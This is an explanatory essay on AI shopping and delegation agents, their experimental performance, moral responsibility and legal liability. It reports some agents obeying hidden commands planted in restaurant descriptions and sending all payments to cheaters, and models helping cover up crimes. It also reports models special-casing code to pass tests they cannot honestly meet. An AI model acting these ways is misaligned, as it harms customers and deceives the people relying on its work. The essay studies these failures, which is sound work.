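When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, the agents built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves. As the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they could see.

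The agents also tended to take the first offer they received. Every model did so at least 60% of the time, and some did so every time. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why having more options led to worse results, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable restaurants is more likely to get its first offer from one of them. If real agents behaved like this, a restaurant would gain more from replying quickly than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

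Some restaurants in the experiment cheated by using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, or commands hidden in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the cheating restaurant.

Each agent in this market was told to do its best for its customer, and no maker took a cut. The losses came from failures of care, which a strict duty of loyalty would not have prevented. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people should stay involved in high-stakes purchases.

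Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested how AI agents shop in a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four. They varied the positions, prices, ratings and labels at random so that they could trace any change in what the agents bought to those factors. In one test, a single item was cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones. GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time when the price gap was small.

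The agents' choices depended heavily on an item's position. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose an item 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it chose the same item about five times as often in the middle of the top row. A "Sponsored" tag slightly reduced an item's chance of selection, but an "Overall Pick" badge raised it from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. With that badge, a seller could charge 65% to 138% more without losing sales.

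This is a problem for the idea of agents as advocates. The shopping platform decides which item sits in the top row and which one gets the badge, so it could steer a customer through an agent that she owns and controls, without paying the agent's maker. Sellers can influence agents too. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to AI buyers. This made no clear difference in three quarters of cases, but in one case it raised a phone cover's share of sales by 23.6 percentage points.

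Better instructions helped only partly. When the researchers told the agents to ignore position, their choices changed little. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but they still favoured some positions. So the phone customer has good reason to say that she cares most about cost, though she shouldn't expect that to remove every bias.

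Neither experiment compared the agents with human shoppers, who also favour products that have trust badges or appear at the top of a page, so the customer might do no better herself. Both experiments tested models from 2025 that companies have since replaced, and the newer models may or may not have the same biases. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to its official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sellers' market shares changed with it.

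### Do people with weaker agents notice?

A customer whose agent bargains badly may lose money to someone with a better one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its staff in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent for each person posted listings and haggled on the office messaging system for a week. The agents closed deals without checking back with anyone, which Anthropic notes it doesn't recommend in the real world.

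The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being given Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Staff learned that the models differed, and which run would count, only after they had filled in a survey. The run that counted used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in their things and exchanged them.

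People with the weaker model got worse deals. In the mixed runs, those with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Across all four runs, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Some gaps were much larger. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

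The evidence on whether people noticed their disadvantage is weaker. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. But 28 people are too few to distinguish a modest preference from chance, so the experiment can't show that they were unable to tell.

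A bad deal would probably be harder to notice outside an experiment. The staff saw all four sets of results side by side, but the phone customer would see only the contract she got. If she doesn't know she overpaid, she won't complain, so a company can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its agents are doing well. The duty to keep her informed should therefore include giving her something to compare her contract with, such as what similar customers paid that month.

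Telling an agent to bargain harder may not make up for a weaker model. Some staff asked their agents to bargain aggressively, and this had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or for how much. Anthropic acknowledges contrary research by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's instructions affected how well their agents did. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the finding that model quality matters most, because it sells both models and charges more for Opus. Still, it assigned the models at random and published the statistics behind its claims.

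One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The interviews had lasted less than ten minutes and evidently hadn't covered his snowboards. The rule for asking first clearly applied here, because one short question would have prevented the purchase.

### Where obedience ends

In a *Nature* comment, Gabriel and colleagues proposed that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user. This has an old legal basis. A human agent's authority covers only what the principal may lawfully do, and the duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. If a customer tells her broker to forge a neighbour's signature, the broker has no duty to obey.

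O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, point out that this arrangement relies on the broker's personal liability, which gives a human a reason to refuse when a client orders a crime. An AI agent has no such reason unless its developer builds in a disposition to refuse. Without that disposition, O'Keefe and colleagues expect a market for "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals and break the law whenever that benefits them. A henchman would often obey the law, because a fine would harm its principal, but it would commit fraud that was unlikely to be detected.

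O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and should require developers and users to make sure that agents are designed to comply. They compare this to company law, under which a state charters a company only for lawful purposes, and directors who deliberately make it break the law breach their duty to the company itself. Their main concern is government. Officials are often immune from lawsuits, so the threat of damages is a weak deterrent, and one of the remaining safeguards is that soldiers and civil servants can refuse unlawful orders. A government would lose that safeguard if it replaced them with AI agents willing to break the law. They therefore want proof that an agent follows the law before a government may use it. They are unsure how far to extend this requirement to private users, and they were writing about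 future agents as competent as human experts, not the shopping agents of 2025.

The proposal depends on developers being able to build such an agent. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that research on AI alignment undermines the assumption that developers can make legal compliance last. That is a serious problem for a scheme that requires proof in advance, because an agent might pass every test and then behave differently in use. But the same problem applies to any rule that developers try to train into a model, including loyalty, and it is a reason to keep penalties and monitoring as well. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars and doesn't claim a consensus. Three of the original proposal's four authors work at that institute.

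To obey the law, an agent has to know what the law requires, and that can be unclear. O'Keefe and colleagues mention an offence of making false written statements to obtain property. In Project Deal, one participant asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy. The agent told the seller of a folding bike, priced at around $75, that it had walked so long that its boots had holes in them, and it got the bike for $65. Presumably no one at Anthropic took the claim literally, but an agent dealing with strangers has to tell a joke from a lie that someone might act on.

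O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the agent rely on its own reading of the law, but worry that it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to ignore the agent's chances of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence, and it would be little help with rules that never reach a court. This approach could also give judges a lot of power, since one ruling might change how every agent behaved. They suggest having a randomly chosen panel of judges hear such disputes first.

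For everyday cases, what a human lawyer would do seems a better guide. Suppose the phone customer thinks her early termination charge is unlawful and tells her agent not to pay. A lawyer would explain the risk and let her decide, because she would bear most of the consequences. The agent can do the same. It should be much more cautious if the legally doubtful act would mainly hurt someone else.

**Unjust law.** Suppose a government makes it a crime to tell people where a protest will be held. An agent that obeys every law would refuse to send a user's message giving the location. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that democratically enacted laws have a legitimacy that a company's choice of values lacks. This is a good argument against letting developers decide which laws count, but it is much weaker in a country where nobody voted for the government. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that legal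 systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and they leave open how strictly agents should comply.

They would start with the most important laws, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law. An agent that always refused to commit fraud but left minor offences to its user's conscience would allow some room for dissent. This doesn't help if the government treats dissent as a serious crime. But a law-following agent need not assist with everything the law permits, so a developer could still build one that declined to compile a list of protesters for the police unless the law required it to.

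Most of the harm a loyal shopping agent could do to other people is probably legal. A customer can lawfully book tables at six restaurants for Saturday and cancel five of them an hour before. Few people do this, because it is tedious and a little embarrassing. Neither would deter an agent, and if thousands of agents did it, the restaurants would suffer badly. A rule based on what one user may lawfully do doesn't account for how easy agents make it.

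Bargaining raises the same problem. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, and $18.63 when both sides had Opus. Part of that gap may reflect different goods, but Anthropic's comparisons of the same items show a gap in the same direction. The stronger agents broke no law and did what their principals wanted, at the expense of their principals' colleagues who had been assigned the weaker model. People generally accept that a skilled negotiator may get a better price than a clumsy one, but they are less forgiving of one who lies or exploits someone plainly confused about what they are signing. An agent could avoid both and still bargain hard, although its developer would have to accept that some customers would prefer an agent with fewer scruples.

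## Who is morally responsible when an agent does wrong?

Suppose again that the phone customer's agent requests the wrong code and she loses her number. This time, nobody at the bill-saving service knew that the agent confused the two codes, the developer had tested it carefully, and the customer's instruction was sensible. It seems unfair to blame any of them, and pointless to blame the software. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and it seems no person can fairly be blamed.

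Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would produce more and more of these cases. With an ordinary product, the user is responsible for what happens when it works as expected, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. A candle's maker is responsible if it explodes, but not if someone carelessly burns down their house with it. A learning machine upsets this division because nobody can predict exactly what it will do. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns by trial and error how to move people around a building, and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and some errors are unavoidable when a machine learns by trial and error.

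The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Some learning machines cause harm that neither their makers nor their users could control or foresee.
3. A machine cannot be to blame for anything.
4. So for some harms, nobody is to blame.

Matthias more or less assumes that the machine can't be to blame, since the paper is about the people involved. The phone agent also differs from the lift because its model usually stays the same between updates. But the agent works out of its maker's sight, on web pages that nobody at the company has read, and Matthias counts that as a loss of control too.

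The argument is weakest on foresight. Matthias denies that statistics can settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't rule out an error in any one of them. But people are often to blame for harms they could foresee only in general. A cook who leaves chicken out overnight is to blame if a diner falls ill, even without knowing which diner it would be. Similarly, a developer that knows its agent requests the wrong code once in every two hundred switches knows that some customers will lose their numbers, though it can't tell which ones. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

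### Replies to the argument

Some philosophers accept the responsibility gap, some think it is real but solvable, and some deny that it exists. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, finds that none of the proposed solutions has won general agreement, and offers another. The paper's example is a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots make a substitute from other parts, so the finished car differs from its design. Calderonio accepts that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button responsible for the whole result. But the robots didn't decide anything, because they ran a program that allowed for adaptation, and they could not refuse to start.

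On this view, makers and users have the foresight that matters, because they start the machine knowing that it may do something unexpected. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which concerns agents that attack computer systems to find their weaknesses, similarly suggests that a user who delegates authority to an agent stays responsible for its foreseeable actions. That seems right for a security professional, who knows what such tools can break. It is less convincing for the phone customer, who pressed the button but knows less about the agent than anyone else involved.

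Another reply is that responsibility doesn't always require control. A parent may apologise and pay for a window that a child broke, even if nobody could have expected the throw. The bill-saving service could likewise promise in advance to answer for whatever its agent does. That would give the customer an explanation and a remedy, which may be all she wants. But it would make the service accountable without making anyone blameworthy, so it fills only part of the gap. The promise must also be made freely. A customer who "accepts responsibility" for the agent through a clause on page nine of the terms of service hasn't meaningfully agreed to it.

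Some philosophers think the real problem is that people have lost control of the machine, and that searching for someone to blame distracts from it. They would rather restore control, for instance by making the agent ask before it requests a code. They deny that makers and users inevitably lack control. Matthias thought that society couldn't do without learning machines, and gave the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. That is a good reason to accept some loss of control in a remote clinic. But nobody has to let a phone agent cancel contracts unsupervised, and Feng and colleagues argued that an agent's autonomy is its developer's choice. More supervision does mean that the agent saves less time.

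One can also accept the whole argument but deny that its conclusion is new or alarming. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost, as it does for many accidents through taxes and insurance. Perhaps people should treat an occasional lost phone number the same way. But a space agency that loses a vehicle bears much of the loss itself, whereas a company whose agent loses other people's numbers can keep its fees and leave those people with the damage. A responsibility gap also does more harm if people exploit it.

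### Cheating through a machine

Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people do take advantage of it, in thirteen experiments with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes the main results. In the die-roll task, participants saw a die land and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others had a machine report for them. Among those who used a machine, the share who stayed honest depended heavily on how they instructed it.

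| Who reports the roll | What the participant does | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each number | 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | Sets the number it will report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Picks training data from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest earlier player | About half |
| A machine with a goal | Picks one of seven settings between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

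To cheat with the rule-following machine, participants had to spell out the lie, for instance by telling it to report a six after a two, whereas with the goal setting they never had to mention a false number. Köbis and Rahwan gave some people a choice about whether to delegate. About half delegated, and they cheated at about the same rate as people who had no choice. This suggests that the higher rates didn't come simply from dishonest people choosing to delegate.

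In later experiments, participants used their own words to instruct an AI model or another person in the die-roll task and in a tax game, where under-reporting income left them with more money. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes one participant who wrote "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Another told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". The researchers found only some evidence that people intended more dishonesty when writing to a machine than to a person.

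Machines and people differed much more clearly in how they responded. The human agents could earn a bonus by doing what the instruction-writer wanted, so refusing could cost them money.

| Instruction | Humans who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, either task | Over 96% | Over 96% |
| Fully dishonest, die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Fully dishonest, tax | 26% | 61% |

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 followed the same pattern. The researchers then tried six ways to stop the models from cheating. Reminders based on the AI companies' ethics statements had a negligible to moderate effect. The most effective method was to add a line to the user's instruction forbidding misreporting in that task, but a user who wants to cheat won't add it.

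A person who sets a vague goal might not know that the machine will lie. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested this explanation in 2025, in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, with 788 people and the same seven settings. Half of the participants could preview the numbers the machine would report at each setting. They previewed settings more than seven times on average, but still asked for as much cheating as everyone else. Changing the labels on the scale had a large effect. When the ends read "accuracy" and "profit", 11% of participants chose full honesty and 31% chose maximum over-reporting. When they read "honesty" and "cheating", 30% chose full honesty and 20% chose maximum over-reporting.

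Not knowing what the machine would do doesn't explain much of the cheating. Someone who previews the false numbers and then picks "maximize profit" has both foresight and control, and is to blame for the lie even though a machine reported the numbers. But a vague goal makes the blame hard to prove. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview with the researchers, Rahwan points out that a log may show the words "maximize my profit" without showing whether the user meant them innocently. Köbis holds the developer responsible as well if a system lacks basic safeguards, and wants limits on instructions that state only a goal in fields such as finance and healthcare. The experiment on wording supports holding developers responsible, because whoever writes the labels affects how many people cheat.

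The tasks have limits. In the experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, maximum cheating earned a participant an extra 25p. Cheating in a die-roll game takes money from a research budget, and Petrova (2025) reports in *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* that the money in the tax game went to charity. People may cheat less when they can picture a victim, or more when thousands of pounds are at stake. Engelmann and colleagues also ask what would seem wrong with "maximizing profit" in a paid online experiment, so some participants may have thought they were playing the game properly. However, Rahwan notes that behaviour in these games predicts fare-dodging and real tax compliance.

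*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonesty will increase as people delegate more, partly because developers design AI systems to please their users. But in the natural-language experiments, about three quarters of the people who had tried both delegating and doing the task themselves said they would rather do such tasks themselves next time. This preference may not hold for real tax returns, which are far more tedious than reporting a die roll.

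### Do newer models still comply?

No one appears to have published a repeat of the die-roll and tax experiments with 2026 models. Researchers have tested newer models on other kinds of wrongdoing, and the results vary widely between developers.

In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive tells an AI agent to help cover up fraud and violent crime. The researchers ran the scenario ten times with each model, and the agent followed the criminal instructions in most runs. Z.ai's GLM 4.7 complied in all ten runs and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused.

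Other experiments give an agent a coding task that it can't honestly complete, because one of the tests its program must pass contradicts the request. The honest response is to tell the user. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 44 model versions cheated in 64% of 2,640 attempts, almost always by writing a special case into the program. GPT-5.2, which always refused to hide a crime, cheated every time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated less than 2% of the time, and the three Claude models released in September and October never did. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), two Claude 5.5 models never cheated in 240 attempts, while three models from other companies cheated in 65% to 86% of theirs.

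Nobody in these coding tests asked the agent to cheat, so the tests are weak evidence about obedience to a dishonest user, but they are relevant to the developer's responsibility. A company can't predict every line its agent will write. Still, the cheating rate fell from 80% to almost nothing between two models, which suggests that developers can have a great deal of control over how often their agents cheat. If one developer can nearly eliminate a fault, others will find it harder to argue that the fault is unavoidable.

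### Can the agent itself be to blame?

People who refused to lie in the tax game gave up a chance of a bonus. The machines that complied had nothing at stake, and the Max Planck researchers suspect that machines comply more readily because they bear no moral burden. This might suggest that the machine did wrong, in which case there would be someone to blame after all.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that an AI agent can't be to blame. To be responsible, a being must be able to commit itself to an action and regard that action as its own, and its thoughts must mean something to the being itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistaken judgement. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models. A model calculates a probability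 for each possible next word or fragment of a word, and the software then picks one, often partly at random, so the same request may produce different answers. Keshet argues that randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an action, even if it can look like a choice between options.

The best case against Keshet comes from compatibilism, the view that an action can be free even if earlier causes fully determine it, provided that it responds to reasons. If the phone customer's agent learns that a number belongs to her brother and stops the cancellation, it seems to have responded to a reason. Keshet replies that the agent only follows statistical correlations. But describing the mechanism doesn't settle whether the agent responds to reasons. A neuroscientist could describe the customer's brain as electrical signals without mentioning reasons, and the customer would still have them.

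The argument about sampling has weaknesses too. A developer can remove the randomness by having the software always take the most probable word. It would be just as unclear whether the agent had chosen anything, because any choosing would have to happen when the software calculates the probabilities. Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training, but this is not true of reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed.

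Keshet has a stronger argument that a model can produce moral language without being committed to it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 86% of the impossible coding tasks. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found a different mismatch. Recent models tended to refuse to help people get round a rule even when it was unjust or absurd, although Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, discussed whether something undermined the rule in 71% of its responses. People are inconsistent too, but they can usually be brought to see the inconsistency as their own failure, and it is much less clear that a model can.

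This evidence doesn't prove that no AI agent could ever be responsible. Whether one could may not matter much to the phone customer, even if treating an agent as a person might be useful in law. Blaming the agent wouldn't get her number back or excuse anyone else. A manager who puts a dishonest employee in charge of the till shares the blame for the theft, even though the employee is a full moral agent. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems, which could be right even if the argument about sampling fails.

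### Many hands

Blame can also be hard to place when several parties contributed to a harm, even if none of them used a learning machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible when it fails. The phone agent also has this problem, because it has several makers.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, analyse the problem mathematically. They count a party as responsible for a harm if

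the harm happened, and the party had an action available that would have prevented it whatever the parties after it did.

Suppose two factories stand on a river, and 15kg of pollutant will kill the fish. If each factory holds 10kg and both dump it, both are responsible, since either could have saved the fish by holding back. Now suppose each holds 20kg, and factory A decides before factory B. If A dumps its 20kg, neither factory is responsible by this definition. B can no longer save the fish, and A couldn't have guaranteed their survival because B might have dumped its own pollutant.

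Jiang and Naumov close the gap by asking who is responsible for it. If A had held back, the fish's survival would have depended on B alone, so B would have been responsible for killing them. A could therefore have ensured that someone was responsible for the harm, which makes A responsible for the gap. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. With more factories, there can be third-order responsibility and higher. They prove that when *n* parties each act once, in turn, at least one of them is always responsible at some order up to *n*. They also prove that checking whether a gap remains after counting responsibility up to order *d* is among the hardest problems at level 2*d* + 1 of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks computing problems by difficulty. The check could become impractical for a long chain of suppliers.

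Most people would blame any factory that poured poison into the river, even if it could not have saved the fish by itself. They would also blame a software company that skipped a safety test it should have run. The idea of second-order responsibility is more useful when every company did its own job reasonably well. The model's developer may have tested it on ordinary requests, while the app's template called both codes a "switch code", and the bill-saving service assumed that the parts worked together. Nobody had the job of testing the whole agent. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible; otherwise, the chair is. The bill-saving service is in the chair's position, because it put the finished agent to work and could have made someone responsible for testing it.

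### Blaming the nearest human

When several companies share responsibility, people may be tempted to blame whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little control can take the blame for an automated system's failure and so protect the system and the company behind it.

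Suppose the bill-saving service employs someone to approve code requests. The employee sees three hundred an hour, which allows twelve seconds for each, and the screen doesn't show which family member uses which number. When a customer loses her number, the log records that the employee clicked "approve". Matthias explained that this kind of supervision fails because the machine may work too fast for the human or have information that the human lacks. An approval is good evidence of responsibility only if the person had the time, the information and the authority to say no. The employee lacked at least two of these, while the people who set the die-roll machine to "maximize profit" had all three.

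The phone customer can end up in the same position as the employee. If her agent asks her twenty trivial questions and then asks whether to "proceed with code request", saying yes doesn't make her responsible for the wrong code. The developer that wrote the question bears more of the blame than she does.

### The wrong code and the false excuse

The replies to Matthias give different verdicts on the customer who lost her number, assuming that everyone acted in good faith.

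| View | The customer | The service that deployed the agent | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is real | Not to blame | Not to blame if it took care | Not to blame if it warned of the risk |
| Whoever starts the agent takes on the risk | Partly responsible, because she made the request | Responsible, because it chose to run the agent | Less clearly responsible, because others started it |
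| Responsibility can be accepted in advance | Responsible only if she freely agreed | Accountable if it promised to answer for the agent | Accountable if it made the same promise |
| The real problem is lost control | Had very little control | Should have required approval | Should have built the agent to ask first |
| Some accidents are nobody's fault | Should not bear the loss alone | Should share the cost without blame | Should share the cost without blame |

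The start-button view and the control view differ most in how much responsibility they assign to the customer and the developer. The start-button view assigns too much to the customer, who learns almost nothing about the risk from typing a request, and too little to the developer, which has had months to study the agent. The control view is more persuasive here because it assigns responsibility according to what each party could have changed. It places most of the responsibility on the service and the developer, in proportions that depend on which of them could have added the approval step. If the customer deploys the agent herself, she still can't test it as a company could, so more of the responsibility passes to the developer.

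The verdict changes if she asks for something dishonest. Suppose she owes an early termination charge and tells the agent to get it waived "whatever it takes". The agent falsely tells her old phone company that she is moving abroad, and the company drops the charge. If she expected a lie like this, she is to blame for it, just as she would be if she had sent a friend to tell it. If she only hoped the agent would find a discount, she is much less to blame, although her instruction was careless. The log would look the same in both cases. The developer is also responsible if it could have built an agent that refused to lie, and her blame doesn't reduce the developer's.

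## Who is legally liable when an agent makes a costly mistake?

The law may offer a remedy even where philosophers see a responsibility gap. The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying their ticket. Its answer linked to another page of the website, which gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

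Commentators often describe the ruling as making Air Canada keep its chatbot's promise, but the tribunal didn't find a binding promise. It found negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, its chatbot gave inaccurate information, and it had not taken reasonable care to prevent this. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (Its own line items actually add up to C$20 more in damages.)

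The damages were the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, so a successful claim for breach of contract would have produced about the same sum. The legal ground still matters for other companies, because taking reasonable care with a chatbot could defeat a claim for negligent misrepresentation but is generally no defence to breach of contract.

Air Canada had also argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but it never explained why. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

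The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* has limited weight. In a post to a mailing list on private law, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, a mistake a better-prepared company wouldn't make. Finally, the chatbot acted for the company that ran it. An agent that shops for a customer isn't part of the shop's website, so the ruling doesn't settle who pays for that agent's mistakes.

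California has since put a similar principle into a statute, AB 316, which has been in force since January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault. The statute doesn't determine which of the companies behind an agent should pay.

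### How agency law divides a loss

The law of agency already covers people who buy things for others. A human assistant has actual authority to do whatever his principal, the person he acts for, told him to do, and anything else he reasonably understands her to want. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant who may spend up to $100 to send a document overnight. He can choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable. If he spends $150, he has exceeded his authority and owes his principal the extra $50.

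Apparent authority protects the shop. It exists when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. If the shopper has sent the same assistant to the same shop for years and always paid the bill, the shop can hold her to his latest purchase, even if she privately gave him a lower limit this time. The assistant can't create this authority just by claiming to have it.

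*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that what the shop knows also affects who is bound by the contract. If the assistant says he is buying for a named person, the contract is between her and the shop. If he doesn't name her, or lets the shop think he is buying for himself, the shop can hold him to the contract as well, because it had no chance to check whether she could pay. This gives human agents a good reason to disclose whom they represent.

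Someone who makes a contract on another person's behalf implicitly guarantees that he has authority to do so. If the assistant had neither actual nor apparent authority, the shopper isn't bound, but the shop can claim its loss from the assistant. If the shop would have made $200 on the sale and can't make that money elsewhere, the assistant owes it $200. The shopper can still become bound by accepting the purchase once she knows the facts, which lawyers call ratification.

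Under these rules the shop nearly always has someone to sue, because the assistant is liable when the shopper isn't. Replacing the assistant with an AI agent removes that protection. The AI agent isn't a legal person and has no money, so nobody can collect the extra $50 or the shop's lost $200 from it. Agency law also requires an agent to agree to act for someone, which software can't do.

Kolt explains why the law can't easily fix this by making agents more like people. A developer could train an agent to care about having its own money, so that fines would influence it, but the agent would then have a reason to put its own interests before its user's. Penalties also wouldn't fix overspending caused by incompetence. Copying agency law too closely is risky too, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal has, so a company might reduce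 its liability by supervising its software less.

Kolt would keep the rule that principals are liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising their agents, and apply something like it to companies that design or deploy AI agents. Liability would fall on those who are best able to prevent the harm and have the resources to remedy it. Agency law also expects more care from specialists. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a dedicated shopping agent would have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant. Kolt warns that large developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave that work to smaller firms, which have less money to spend on safety.

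Desai and Riedl don't want to treat software as a legal agent. They use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to prevent, and argue that online commerce already prevents many of them. In one of their examples, a historian asks an agent to find references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a book, but two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other, and the cheapest copy costs $24 million. The agent tries to buy it, but the historian's card company declines the payment.

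Card limits are a good safeguard against ruinous purchases, but most are far too high to stop a more ordinary mistake. With an alert for every payment over $250, which Desai and Riedl also suggest, the customer would at least learn of the mistake in time to do something about it.

### A $900 phone with a $500 limit

Suppose an American shopper tells an AI agent to buy a phone for no more than $500. The agent logs in to her account at an online shop and uses her saved card to buy one for $900. The shop accepts returns but keeps 15% of the price ($135), and return shipping costs another $15.

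The shop's claim for the $900 is strong. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. Under section 14, software acting for a buyer can make a contract with software acting for a seller, even if no person reviews the deal. The Act's drafters explained that the intention needed for a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the US law firm Proskauer, concludes that the Act seems to make the user responsible by default.

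Proskauer also sees a weakness in the drafters' explanation. The shopper used the agent, but a developer programmed it, and the two may have different intentions. The developer might, for example, have built the agent to favour a partner's shop. That probably wouldn't release the shopper from this contract, but it would strengthen a claim against the developer.

Ordinary agency law supports the same conclusion. The agent had no actual authority to spend $900, but the shop saw only the customer's account and card, and knew nothing about her limit. If the agent had told the shop about the limit, the shop could hardly claim it believed she had approved the purchase. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* notes, however, that a retailer may struggle to prove afterwards what an agent was allowed to do, and may bear the cost of a disputed sale in the meantime.

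Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) lets people cancel some electronic transactions made by mistake, but lawyers disagree about how broadly it applies. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that customers can reverse a purchase if their agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view.

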